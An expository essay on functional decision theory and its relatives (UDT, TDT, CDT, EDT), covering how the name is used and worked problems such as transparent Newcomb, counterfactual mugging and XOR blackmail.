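Cooperating is better by 2r + 1, whatever r is. The same holds for the inmate, so both cooperate without comparing policies. Mutual defection follows only if each player cares solely about her assigned role.

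The post's wider criticism still holds, because the published rule does fail on Dai's problem involving two numbered copies. Both copies receive the same payoff in that problem, so averaging over the numbers makes no difference.

A reader replied by quoting the footnote about policies and arguing that the problem goes away if the function returns a policy instead of an act. The fault would then lie in the simpler versions of both FDT and UDT, and the same change would fix both. The poster accepted this and worked out how to add a variable for the policy upstream of every individual decision, let its values be all possible combinations of decisions, and intervene on that variable. The poster was "a little disappointed" that the paper hadn't used this formulation, since the distinction seemed critical, and added a note to the post saying that its objection might not apply to the preferred version.

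### What else changes when the output changes

Policy selection doesn't tell the agent which arrows to draw in the graph G. Schwarz makes this one of his main complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible but don't explain how to compute the probability of each outcome under that supposition. He also has three more specific worries.

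One question is what follows from an impossible supposition. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever it implies, including contradictions. Under that rule, if FDT in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains $1,000,000, and that it contains a round square.

An FDT agent avoids this because she follows the graph's arrows and doesn't ask what else the supposition implies. But someone has to choose the arrows. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates the difficulty with the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Taken literally, this implies, by subtraction, that no number equals itself. It could also mean that addition behaves differently only in certain cases, which would leave other sums unchanged.

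Schwarz also doubts that the agent's numbers are still probabilities after she makes the supposition. The agent is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, yet she also gives probability 1 to something that basic arithmetic rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected utility from axioms about preference and belief, but according to Schwarz, that theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

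His remaining worry is about what the agent should assume FDT returns for other inputs. Suppose FDT returns B for one problem and B′ for another. If the agent imagines that it returns A for the first instead, should she still assume that it returns B′ for the second? If not, she may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The guard faces this question when she asks what the inmate would do.

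Schwarz wonders why the agent has to suppose something impossible. She could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A, which is false but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which she imagines using a different decision function. They reply that she must then imagine every predictor of her real function predicting the new one instead, so she still needs a way to work out what would change. That is a fair point about the work involved, but it doesn't show that she has to suppose an impossibility.

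They also argue that she doesn't need a general theory. She only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function returned something else, and people can often answer such questions. It is harder when the description of a case doesn't specify what depends on her function's output, or how.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes an agent who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she thinks that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Levinstein and Soares draw an arrow from her algorithm to whether she is a psychopath, because they take psychopaths to be people who are disposed to do such things. If she supposes that she presses the button, she must also suppose that she is a psychopath, so she refrains. They acknowledge another model, in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning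 and partly controls her actions directly. Her algorithm's output would then be no evidence of whether she is a psychopath, and she would press the button if the prior chance that she is one were low enough.

It is just as unclear which other agents depend on her output. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them.

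This assumes that he and his father share an output. The published rule guarantees this only if they have the same probabilities, graph and observations, which no father and son do. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT also needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together. According to *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, without such an account, even solving the problem of impossible suppositions would give only "Self-FDT", which can be relied on to cooperate only with exact copies of itself.

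UDT 1.0 has a corresponding gap, because Dai never specified M. Anyone free to choose G can change what FDT recommends about the button, just as McAllister could choose M to suit a problem. If a predictor is stated to run the agent's program, M and G should both include that link, and the two theories then agree. If we're told only that a father and son think alike, we can't tell whether the theories disagree without both an M and a G.

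## Since 2017: a family name or one specific theory

So far, "FDT" has meant the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares published, or the policy version they said they preferred, but other people use the name more broadly. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had been treating FDT as an updateless version of CDT. In 2021 he asked researchers at MIRI for a case in which FDT and an updateless version of EDT give different verdicts. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records their replies. Demski said that updateless EDT is a specific theory, while FDT is a framework for decision theories "in the MIRI style". Bensinger agreed that FDT was a framework, but thought it was a narrower one. Garrabrant thought it mainly answered a question about what an agent is.

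The disagreement affects what "FDT" recommends, because some theories that Demski would include refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and others pay.

### Why the paper does not say "UDT"

In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, one commenter called FDT a rebranding of UDT. Another called it a downgrade because the published rule lacks the search over policies that Dai had added in UDT 1.1. Bensinger then explained the new name as he understood it.

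He thought the name "UDT" was less likely to catch on, and it had come to refer to many different things, often with a modifier. "UDT 1.1" was clearer but awkward to say. The number of variants has grown since then, and LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* now lists posts about modal UDT, UDT2, UDT1.01, open-minded UDT and geometric UDT.

Bensinger's other reason was that "UDT" combined two ideas. He had heard someone describe it as "FDT + a theory of anthropics" (reasoning about which instance, place or time one occupies). Under the FDT part, an agent chooses by imagining that her fixed decision function returns different outputs. Under the anthropic part, her expectations about what she will experience don't make sense, and only decisions, and the mixture of probability and utility behind them, matter. With a separate name for the first idea, people could judge each on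 its own.

He also wrote, in a comment that riceissa quotes, that accepting FDT doesn't necessarily commit anyone to some of the philosophical ideas about updatelessness and logical prior probability that Dai and MIRI happen to accept. riceissa wasn't sure which ideas he meant, but guessed that they included treating the world as a program and Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists.

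Under the printed rule, the absent-minded driver continues with probability 2/3 at each exit. He may also have a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit. The rule doesn't use this credence, but it doesn't imply that the credence is meaningless. However, he can't follow the rule and also update before choosing, because the rule doesn't condition on what he observes. Bensinger's claim is therefore right about the philosophy surrounding updatelessness, but someone who accepts the printed rule still has to choose updatelessly.

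Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT as "a new decision theory", which is odd if it was supposed to cover several theories. Bensinger attributes the wording to their audience of philosophers, who call CDT a decision theory even though they have interpreted it in dozens of ways. He guessed that people around MIRI might sort ten decision algorithms into about eight theories, while a philosopher would see about two.

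### Why Dai declined to be a co-author

According to the Alignment Forum's page on TDT, Yudkowsky and Soares tried to include Dai as a co-author and to get Dai to agree that the paper represented the spirit of UDT. But the paper came to rely heavily on ideas from CDT, and Dai declined.

Soares gave much the same account in an email that Bensinger posted. He said that Dai's disagreement was one reason the paper didn't use the name "UDT" or cite Dai much. He had tried to make the formalisation general enough to allow for Dai's approach, although the paper's emphasis was elsewhere.

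Dai later gave three reasons in the comments on riceissa's comparison:

- Conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution seemed simpler and more elegant.
- Dai knew of no compelling argument for reasoning about impossible suppositions with causal graphs. Evidential UDT had unsolved problems, and Dai was happy for people to explore the causal approach, but wasn't convinced that it would solve them.
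- UDT had used conditioning from the start, so people would wonder what had changed Dai's mind if Dai's name appeared on a paper about a causal version.

The agent conditions on the statement "source code X outputs Y", where X is her own code. Dai thought logical uncertainty was necessary just to define what it means for an agent to condition on her own decision. The alternative was to make "I" a basic element of the agent's picture of the world, which Dai expected to cause all kinds of problems.

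Conditioning and intervening can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that differs from hers. The payoffs are the same as for the two computers in separate rooms: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets nothing. What each program does depends partly on whether an unproved theorem is true. She thinks each program cooperates with probability 0.9 if the theorem is true and 0.1 if it is false, independently of the other, and she gives the theorem a 50% chance of being true.

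| | Chance that the other program cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She conditions on "my program cooperates" | 0.82 | $820,000 |
| She conditions on "my program defects" | 0.18 | $181,000 |
| She intervenes to make her output "cooperate" | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| She intervenes to make her output "defect" | 0.5 | $501,000 |

If she conditions, her own cooperation is evidence for the theorem and therefore for the other program's cooperation, so she cooperates. If she intervenes, she cuts the arrow from the theorem to her output, and the other program's chance of cooperating stays at 0.5, so she defects. A supporter of the causal approach could still get her to cooperate by drawing an arrow from her output to the other program's, but would have to justify that arrow.

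This leaves it unclear whether Dai's theory is a kind of FDT. Bensinger said that the paper was meant to leave open the choice between conditioning and intervening, but had failed to make this clear. He had also noticed people using "FDT" for the more CDT-like versions of UDT, though he thought it was meant to name the larger family. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but prefer to think of it as causal in the logical sense, because the dependence each theory is meant to capture appears to be the same. They add that the comparison is hard because nobody has formally defined either theory.

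### Who uses the name for what

In its broadest sense, FDT is an umbrella term for TDT, UDT and their relatives. According to the Alignment Forum's page, FDT is an attempt to state the general motivation behind TDT and UDT, and the FDT paper leaves open whether the agent updates. Demski said that FDT "may or may not be updateless", and that its updateful version is basically TDT.

This is hard to defend as a description of the paper. Carlsmith objected that the theory in the paper seemed to be updateless, since it would pay in counterfactual mugging, and the formula supports him. Demski was defending a looser idea of what the theories have in common. He thought it reasonable to believe that updatelessness is doomed and that agents need some other way to pay. On this view, wanting to pay would still be typical of MIRI-style decision theory, even for someone who rejected updatelessness as a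 principle.

Garrabrant also uses the name broadly. He sorts theories by whether the agent identifies with an algorithm or a physical object, whether she reasons causally or evidentially, and whether she updates. He takes FDT to be mostly about identifying with one's algorithm, and says the paper "may or may not" take a position on the other two questions.

Bensinger's umbrella term covers fewer theories. It includes theories like UDT, which identify the agent with her algorithm and don't update, but excludes TDT. He doesn't say whether the agent must compare policies, so both UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 seem to belong.

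Philosophers usually treat FDT as one theory. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, both call it "a novel decision theory". Kocurek also examines its need for an account of what follows from impossible suppositions. Schwarz attributes definite recommendations to it. MacAskill mentions "variants" of FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), but focuses on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper to have "a clear object of discussion".

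MacDermott and colleagues also treat FDT as one theory, but their version differs slightly from the one in the FDT paper. Their agent chooses a whole decision rule and doesn't condition on her observations. They note that the published rule selects an act, and say that, for simplicity, they treat it as selecting a whole decision rule. They use "FDT" as short for "updateless FDT", but "CDT" and "EDT" as short for the updateful versions of those theories.

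Arbital avoids some of the confusion by calling the family "logical decision theories" (LDT) and treating FDT as one variant. riceissa also counts TDT, FDT and the versions of UDT as logical decision theories. riceissa's table leaves unspecified whether an LDT agent updates and whether it compares acts or policies, and it divides FDT into "FDT-action" and "FDT-policy".

### Testing the names on two problems

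Two problems from earlier show how far each use of the name determines what an agent will choose. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who has seen tails must decide whether to pay $100. In the number-assignment problem, two copies of an agent are given different numbers, and each wins $10 if they choose different letters.

| What "FDT" refers to | Does the agent pay after tails? | Do the copies choose different letters? |
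|---|---|---|
| The wide umbrella, including TDT | Open | Open |
| Bensinger's umbrella of UDT-like theories | Yes | Open |
| The rule printed in 2017 | Yes | No, if the graph treats the two numbers alike |
| An updateless, policy-based theory | Yes | Yes, if both break ties in the same way |
| A member of the LDT family | Yes, in both of riceissa's versions | Depends on the version |

As a family name, "functional decision theory" doesn't determine the first answer, because TDT recommends refusing to pay and UDT recommends paying. It doesn't determine the second either, partly because nobody has settled what TDT recommends there. Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault as UDT 1.0, whereas Demski thought that TDT already included the idea that an agent controls her policy, though not combined with updatelessness.

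An agent who compares policies will still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if she updates first. Once she has updated on tails, every policy that includes paying leaves her $100 poorer than the same policy with refusing instead. Demski gave this example when Carlsmith asked for a case that separates an agent who updates and then evaluates policies from one who doesn't update. To settle both problems, a definition of FDT therefore has to specify both whether the agent evaluates policies and whether she updates.

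It also has to specify what the agent supposes when she considers a policy. In riceissa's formula for FDT-policy, the agent supposes that the function returns the policy π given her observation x, and then applies π to x. When a reader questioned the notation, riceissa replied that the supposition probably doesn't need to mention x.

In the number-assignment problem, mentioning x would keep the copies from coordinating. Copy 1 would suppose that the function returns π given "1", but copy 2's choice depends on what the function returns given "2". If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to choose either letter, every policy is worth $5 to it. If both break the tie alphabetically, both select "A for 1, A for 2" and win nothing. They coordinate only if the supposition is about the function's whole policy, whichever number it receives. MacDermott and colleagues' definition works this way,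 as does the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's footnotes.

Anyone who writes the theory as a program has to make these choices. In a later comment on riceissa's post, Alex Flint described implementing CDT, EDT and "something I'm generically calling 'FDT'" in about 45 lines of Python. He guessed that the last was some particular sub-variant of FDT. The code didn't yet represent observations, so he couldn't implement Parfit's hitchhiker. The program also couldn't distinguish most of the versions in the table, because without observations a policy is just an act and there is nothing to update on.

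### What this does to claims that FDT wins or fails

If FDT includes TDT, "FDT wins in counterfactual mugging" can only mean that some versions of FDT win. This makes the claim too easy to defend, because a defender could answer each new problem with whichever version handles it, and a critic could pick whichever version fails. Neither would be testing a single theory that someone could follow across problems.

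The post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) compares mismatched versions of FDT and UDT. It compares the published, act-based FDT with the policy-based UDT 1.1, and concludes that UDT, or something like it, should be the optimal theory for an AI that can modify itself, and that FDT should not. A fair comparison would match the published FDT with UDT 1.0, or a policy-based FDT with UDT 1.1.

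Defenders of FDT can fairly appeal to the policy version, which was in the footnotes from the start, but this only answers objections about choosing acts separately. An objection to paying after seeing tails applies to both versions, since neither updates. An objection that nobody knows how to draw the graph applies to both versions and to TDT.

In 2026 the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog made two charges against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The first is that FDT has no real content. Its recommendations depend on whether a predictor's algorithm would return something different if the agent's did, and the blogger argues that there is no fact about this unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Without one, FDT would give no answer even in Newcomb's problem.

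The other charge is that the recommendations FDT "supposedly" gives are absurd. The main example is MacAskill's Bomb problem, in which an agent sees a live bomb in one of two boxes. A nearly perfect predictor put it there because she predicted that the agent would pay $100 to take the other box. According to the essay, FDT tells the agent to take the box with the bomb.

How far the second objection applies depends on which version of FDT is meant. The agent takes the box with the bomb only if she treats its contents as depending on her output, even though she can see the bomb. If she holds her observation fixed, as in MacDermott and colleagues' updateful FDT, she pays the $100. So someone who uses "FDT" for the whole family of theories can reject the recommendation to take the bomb and still endorse a version of FDT, but someone who defends the published rule can't.

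The charge that FDT has no content is harder to avoid by switching to another version of it. In a comment on riceissa's post, Demski described CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT as "clusters", general ideas that can be formalized in several ways. Causal counterfactuals alone have many formalizations, which may have significantly different consequences. So having a name that covers several theories is not a defect specific to FDT. The essay itself quotes Schwarz's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore almost all the detailed formulations of CDT.

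But causal decision theorists have several worked-out accounts of the suppositions they use. Demski called logical counterfactuals "wide open" because no account of them is accepted, although he mentioned proof-based modal decision theory as a concrete proposal. Even a defender of FDT who specifies which version she means may be unable to say what it recommends unless the links between algorithms are stipulated.

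The replies to the same essay on LessWrong show that usage remains unsettled. One commenter ranks "UDT/FDT" as a single entry between EDT and CDT. Another says that many philosophers working in industry accept "some flavor of FDT". A third points out that the rule in *Cheating Death in Damascus* works like UDT 1.0 and that the paper mentions UDT 1.1 only indirectly.

Another response, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), argues that FDT "does actually give the right answers", though its author admits not knowing enough about the research on logical counterfactuals to judge the first charge. The quoted claim is too strong for the rule as printed, because two copies that follow it can both choose A in the number-assignment problem. It is more plausible for the policy version, provided that we have specified what depends on the agent's policy and accept judging her choices ex ante.

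### Whether FDT and CDT are rivals at all

Sylvester Kollin argued on LessWrong in 2022 that no version of FDT can be compared directly with CDT and EDT. Kollin argues that only two of Garrabrant's three questions belong to decision theory. The other, whether an agent is an algorithm or a physical object, is about what agents are, and Kollin thinks people should answer it before they compare theories.

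On this view, the FDT of the 2017 paper is an updateless CDT for agents who think of themselves as algorithms, and TDT is the updateful version. In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, neither player observes anything relevant, so updating makes no difference. FDT recommends cooperating only because it treats the twin as another instance of the same agent. Kollin compares this to a dispute between two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure and pain matter but disagree about which beings are conscious. Their theories recommend different acts, but their disagreement is not about ethics.

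Kollin invents "genetic decision theory", which identifies an agent with her genes, to show why better results don't settle the matter. Identical twins count as one agent under this theory, so each cooperates with the other. The theory also outperforms CDT by the standard that favours FDT, but nobody would adopt it for that reason.

The smoking lesion raises the same difficulty for comparisons with EDT. A follower of EDT who thinks of herself as an algorithm can reason that she would smoke because her decision theory recommends it. That puts her in a different group from the people in the statistics, so smoking is no longer evidence that she has the lesion. She therefore smokes, as an FDT agent does. FDT's apparent advantage over EDT may come from its view of the agent as an algorithm.

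A commenter objected that genetic decision theory is mistaken. Real twins sometimes make different decisions, and an agent who assumed otherwise would cooperate with a twin who defects. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same input, however, always make the same decision. The commenter therefore thought evidence could show which things to count as the same agent, and to what degree. Kollin agreed that the genetic picture is bad, but replied that this is because it is inaccurate, not because of how much money its followers win.

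Kollin's advice is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the argument. Published FDT has a different picture of the agent from ordinary CDT and, unlike CDT, doesn't update, so a problem on which they disagree doesn't by itself show which difference is responsible. An updateless CDT agent would still defect against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, so the two theories disagree there because they picture the agent differently. TDT shares FDT's picture of the agent, but a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so FDT's recommendation to pay depends on not updating.

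Separating the questions doesn't show that FDT and CDT have no real disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT misjudges what would change if the agent chose differently, so they object to its accuracy as well as its winnings. A causal decision theorist can agree that two copies of a program will print the same word, but she denies that this makes one copy's output a consequence of the other's choice. She would deny it no matter how much the copies won by cooperating.

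## 2019 to 2026: the test problems that tell the variants apart

If two decision theories really differ, there should be some problem in which they recommend different acts. riceissa used this as a test in 2019 and looked for one such problem for each pair of theories. The comparison groups the printed FDT with UDT 1.0 and the policy-based FDT with UDT 1.1, which leaves five entries and ten pairs. Four problems are enough to separate them all:

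| Problem | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | CDT takes both boxes | EDT, TDT, UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 take one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | CDT and EDT refuse to pay | TDT, UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | CDT, EDT and TDT refuse to pay | UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 pay |
| Number assignment | Two UDT 1.0 copies choose the same letter | Two UDT 1.1 copies choose different letters |

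riceissa knew of no problem that separates UDT 1.0 from the printed FDT, and asked readers to suggest one.

TDT's payment in the hitchhiker row is puzzling, because TDT updates, as EDT does, and someone who knows she is safe in the city seems to gain nothing by paying. In 2023 MacDermott and colleagues defined updateful FDT, another theory that updates and uses logical suppositions. It takes the money in a problem very like the hitchhiker.

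### A separate variable for the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues draw graphs in which every ordinary variable has a partner that fixes how it responds to its inputs. For the agent's act, D, this partner is her decision rule, R, which assigns an act to each observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from R to D. A path also runs from R to the prediction, because the predictor responds to how she is disposed to choose. Her utility, U, depends on the act and the prediction.

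An agent can condition on D or R, or she can intervene on either, and her graph can be physical or logical. This gives six theories, where Obs is what she has observed:

| | Evidential | Causal (physical graph) | Functional (logical graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT: E(U given D, Obs) | CDT: E(U given do(D), Obs) | Updateful FDT: E(U given do(D), Obs) |
| Updateless | Updateless EDT: E(U given R) | Updateless CDT: E(U given do(R)) | FDT: E(U given do(R)) |

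A CDT agent sets her act D, which cuts the arrow from her rule R. She therefore can't infer anything about the prediction from her act, and she takes both boxes. An EDT agent keeps the arrow, so she infers her rule from her act and the prediction from her rule, and she takes one box. An FDT agent sets R, which changes both the act and the prediction.

The theories also need different evidence. EDT needs only observations of what similar agents did and what they got. CDT needs an experiment that assigns acts to those agents at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign whole rules instead. Nobody knows what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention, which MacDermott and colleagues call an epistemic problem for FDT. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it seems to disagree with FDT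 only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

Their scheme simplifies the one that Garrabrant proposed in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Garrabrant's three questions have two answers each, which allows eight combinations. MacDermott and colleagues argue that whether the agent is an algorithm or a physical object doesn't matter to someone who reasons evidentially, because what she does here and now is evidence of what agents like her do elsewhere, however she thinks of herself. Dropping that question for evidential theories leaves six combinations. MacDermott and colleagues admit in a footnote that Dai's evidential UDT doesn't fit well, since it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion.

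In the same exchange, Demski wanted to increase the number of combinations to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 by splitting "I am an algorithm" into choosing an act for all one's instances and choosing a policy. This split makes room for UDT 1.0, which is updateless but compares acts. The 2023 scheme has no place for it because every updateless theory there chooses a policy.

### Transparent Newcomb

The transparent Newcomb problem is the main test of whether a theory updates. As before, the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the large box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that the large box is full.

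Because she sees the boxes before choosing, she has four policies instead of two, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | Take the large box only | $990,000 |
| Take the large box only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take the large box only | $10,010 |

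Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whatever they see. They usually find the large box empty, so they average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT recommends taking one box in the ordinary problem because doing so is evidence that the large box is full. Here the agent can already see whether it is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

Either agent would bind herself in advance to the policy in the second row, and should pay up to $979,010 to do so. An updateless agent follows that policy without having to bind herself. When she sees the million, she takes it and leaves the $1,000.

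Many people think this is a mistake, since she can see that the extra $1,000 is hers if she wants it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the argument over such recommendations as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. The figures in the table don't settle the argument, because they are averages over agents who haven't yet seen the boxes, and among agents who do see the million, those who take both boxes leave with more.

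### What the predictor has to predict

In some versions of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do. Consider a contrary agent who takes one box if she sees that the million is missing and both if she sees that it is there. If the predictor forecasts that she will take one box, he fills the large box, and she takes both. If he forecasts that she will take both, he leaves the large box empty, and she takes one. He is wrong either way, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about her.

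One philosopher avoids this by banning such agents from the problem. A simpler fix is to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, as Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* does. He can correctly forecast that the contrary agent would then take both boxes, so he leaves the box empty. She takes only the empty box and gets nothing. His forecast is still correct because it covered only what she would do if the box were full.

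MacDermott and colleagues turn this into a general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's rule, not on her act. If it depended on her act, an arrow would run from the act to the prediction and, because she sees the prediction, another would run back to the act. Their graphs don't allow such loops. With the rule in the graph, the arrows run from rule to prediction to act, without a loop. They add that the difficulty isn't specific to causal claims, since the statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of cases where the agent takes one box is also false of the contrary agent.

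Demski thinks this confusion was once common on LessWrong. People had accepted that they should choose for all their instances but still thought in terms of acts, and the problem can look badly defined until one thinks in terms of policies.

### Twins and stolen source code

Updateless CDT and FDT give the same answer in the transparent Newcomb problem, but different answers in the prisoner's dilemma between twins who share source code. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the dilemma, each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other twin gets 0.

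A CDT agent defects, as in the case of the two identical computers. Becoming updateless doesn't help her, because she has no relevant observations and, on the physical graph, changing her rule doesn't change her twin's. On the logical graph, it changes both, so an FDT agent compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

CDT's calculation is correct for someone who can reprogram one twin after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein point out that she should make that twin defect. But someone writing the program that both twins will run should make it cooperate. Cooperating can be better even if the twins don't always make the same choice. If they do so 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 75%.

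They also describe a blackmail case, *retro blackmail*, that separates the two theories when there is something to observe. As before, a researcher may release a virus that costs an AI $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he expects payment. This time he bases his prediction on the AI's original source code, which he acquired earlier. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself to refuse payment.

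The AI should take the chance to rewrite itself so that it refuses to pay, because the researcher could work out from the original code that it would. But an AI that follows CDT treats the program he is studying as separate from itself. It reasons that if that program would choose the rewrite, no virus will come whatever the AI does. If the program wouldn't, the virus will come anyway, and refusing will cost $50 million more than paying. The AI therefore turns down the rewrite, and in some versions it would spend $49 million to avoid it. Updateless CDT also pays the researcher, although it refuses when he bases his prediction on the AI's current rule.

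This casts doubt on MacDermott and colleagues' 2023 verdict that updateless CDT takes one box in both of Newcomb's problems. They reached it because, in their graph, a physical change to the agent's rule changes the prediction. If the predictor had studied only the source code that the rule came from, the graph would look like the twins' graph, and updateless CDT would take both boxes. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify whether the predictor studied the rule or the source code.

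### XOR blackmail

EDT and updateful FDT agree about Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the twin prisoner's dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues cite XOR blackmail to separate them, a problem Soares and Fallenstein had described as "Evidential Blackmail".

An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. If exactly one of two statements is true (an "exclusive or", or XOR), he sends the AI a message asking for $100 million. The statements are that there is a scandal and that the AI would pay on receiving the message. He explains all this in the message, but doesn't say which statement is true.

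| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Message arrives, −$100 million | No message, −$150 million | −$100.2 million |
| Refuse | No message, $0 | Message arrives, −$150 million | −$0.6 million |

Once the message has arrived, an AI that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An AI that follows CDT refuses. So does one that follows updateless EDT, because before the message arrives, learning that its rule is to refuse would give it no evidence about whether there is a scandal.

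Defenders of EDT answer the smoking lesion with the *tickle defence*, which says that a smoker who notices her urge to smoke already has whatever evidence smoking would give her about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, points out that no amount of self-knowledge helps against the blackmailer. Once the message has arrived, the link between paying and the absence of a scandal is perfect.

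MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT "intuitively" disagrees with EDT in XOR blackmail, which would mean that it refuses to pay. But if we apply their formula literally, updateful FDT pays, just as EDT does. For updateful FDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem, setting the act has to change the prediction, so they suggest reversing the arrow between rule and act. In XOR blackmail, setting the act to "pay" then makes the prediction "pay" as well. There is never a scandal in the cases where the message still arrives, so the AI loses $100 million. If we set the act to "refuse", there is a scandal in every case where the message arrives, and the AI loses $150 million.

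The AI would refuse only if it first used the message to estimate the chance of a scandal, and then kept that estimate fixed while considering different acts. The verdict depends on whether it updates before or after it supposes an act.

### Updating before or after the supposition

The order makes no difference to CDT in these problems, because what an agent has already seen isn't an effect of what she is about to do. On a logical graph it can depend on her output. The hitchhiker is in the city, the large box is full and the message has arrived partly because of what someone predicted she would do. There are then three ways to proceed:

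- *Suppose, then update.* The agent sets her output, works out what would follow, and discards every history in which she wouldn't have observed what she did. This is the literal reading of updateful FDT.
- *Update, then suppose.* She uses her observation to learn about things that don't depend on her output. Then she sets the output and recomputes everything that does depend on it, which may include the observation.
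- *Never update.* She sets her output or her policy and keeps every history, as FDT and UDT require.

The results below assume perfect predictors, except in the first row, where each predictor must have a tiny chance of error. Without that chance, there would be no history in which the agent sees a full box and takes both boxes, or reaches the city and refuses to pay the driver.

| | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | XOR blackmail, message received | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
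|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose, then update | Take both | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Update, then suppose | Take one | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Never update | Take one | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

In XOR blackmail, let s be the probability the AI ends up assigning to a scandal after reading the message. If the AI updates on the message and then supposes each action in turn, refusing has an expected cost of s × $150 million. Paying costs that plus (1 − s) × $100 million, so refusing is better unless the AI is certain of a scandal, in which case the two are equal.

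A TDT agent pays the driver because she first updates on what she has observed and then supposes each possible output of her decision. Yudkowsky wrote explicitly in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that if the agent already knows some of her output's consequences, she recomputes what they would have been under each output she considers.

The verdicts don't really conflict. Casper calls the hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb problems isomorphic, and for this purpose they are, because being in the city corresponds to seeing the million and keeping the fare corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. In both problems, TDT gives up the extra money and updateful FDT takes it.

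TDT is therefore not the updateful FDT of 2023. When Demski said in 2021 that "updateful FDT is basically TDT", the term had no formula yet and meant only a theory that updates and chooses for all its instances. MacDermott and colleagues believed their 2023 version was new, apart from some similarity to a 2012 proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

Notation has helped make the difference harder to see. Hintze's formula for TDT, which riceissa quotes, gives the probability, in light of the observation, that a certain outcome would follow if the algorithm returned a. riceissa's version in FDT's notation lists the observation and the supposition as two conditions without showing which comes first. Someone could apply that version by supposing first and then updating, and refuse to pay the driver, contrary to riceissa's table.

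### Where the order is hard to keep

Updating first works only if the agent knows what depends on her output. Drescher showed in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) how easily TDT could get this wrong. In his version of the transparent boxes, the predictor computes whether the agent would take only the large box if she saw it full, and whether some distant digit of pi is zero, which she thinks is 10% likely. The large box holds the million if exactly one of these is true, and the agent sees that it does.

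Yudkowsky had told Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second lets us infer something new about the first. By that standard, the digit of pi depends on her choice: it is zero if she takes both boxes and nonzero if she takes only one. The large box is full either way, so she takes both. But agents who reason like this find the large box full only 10% of the time and average $101,000. Agents who take only the large box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, average $900,100.

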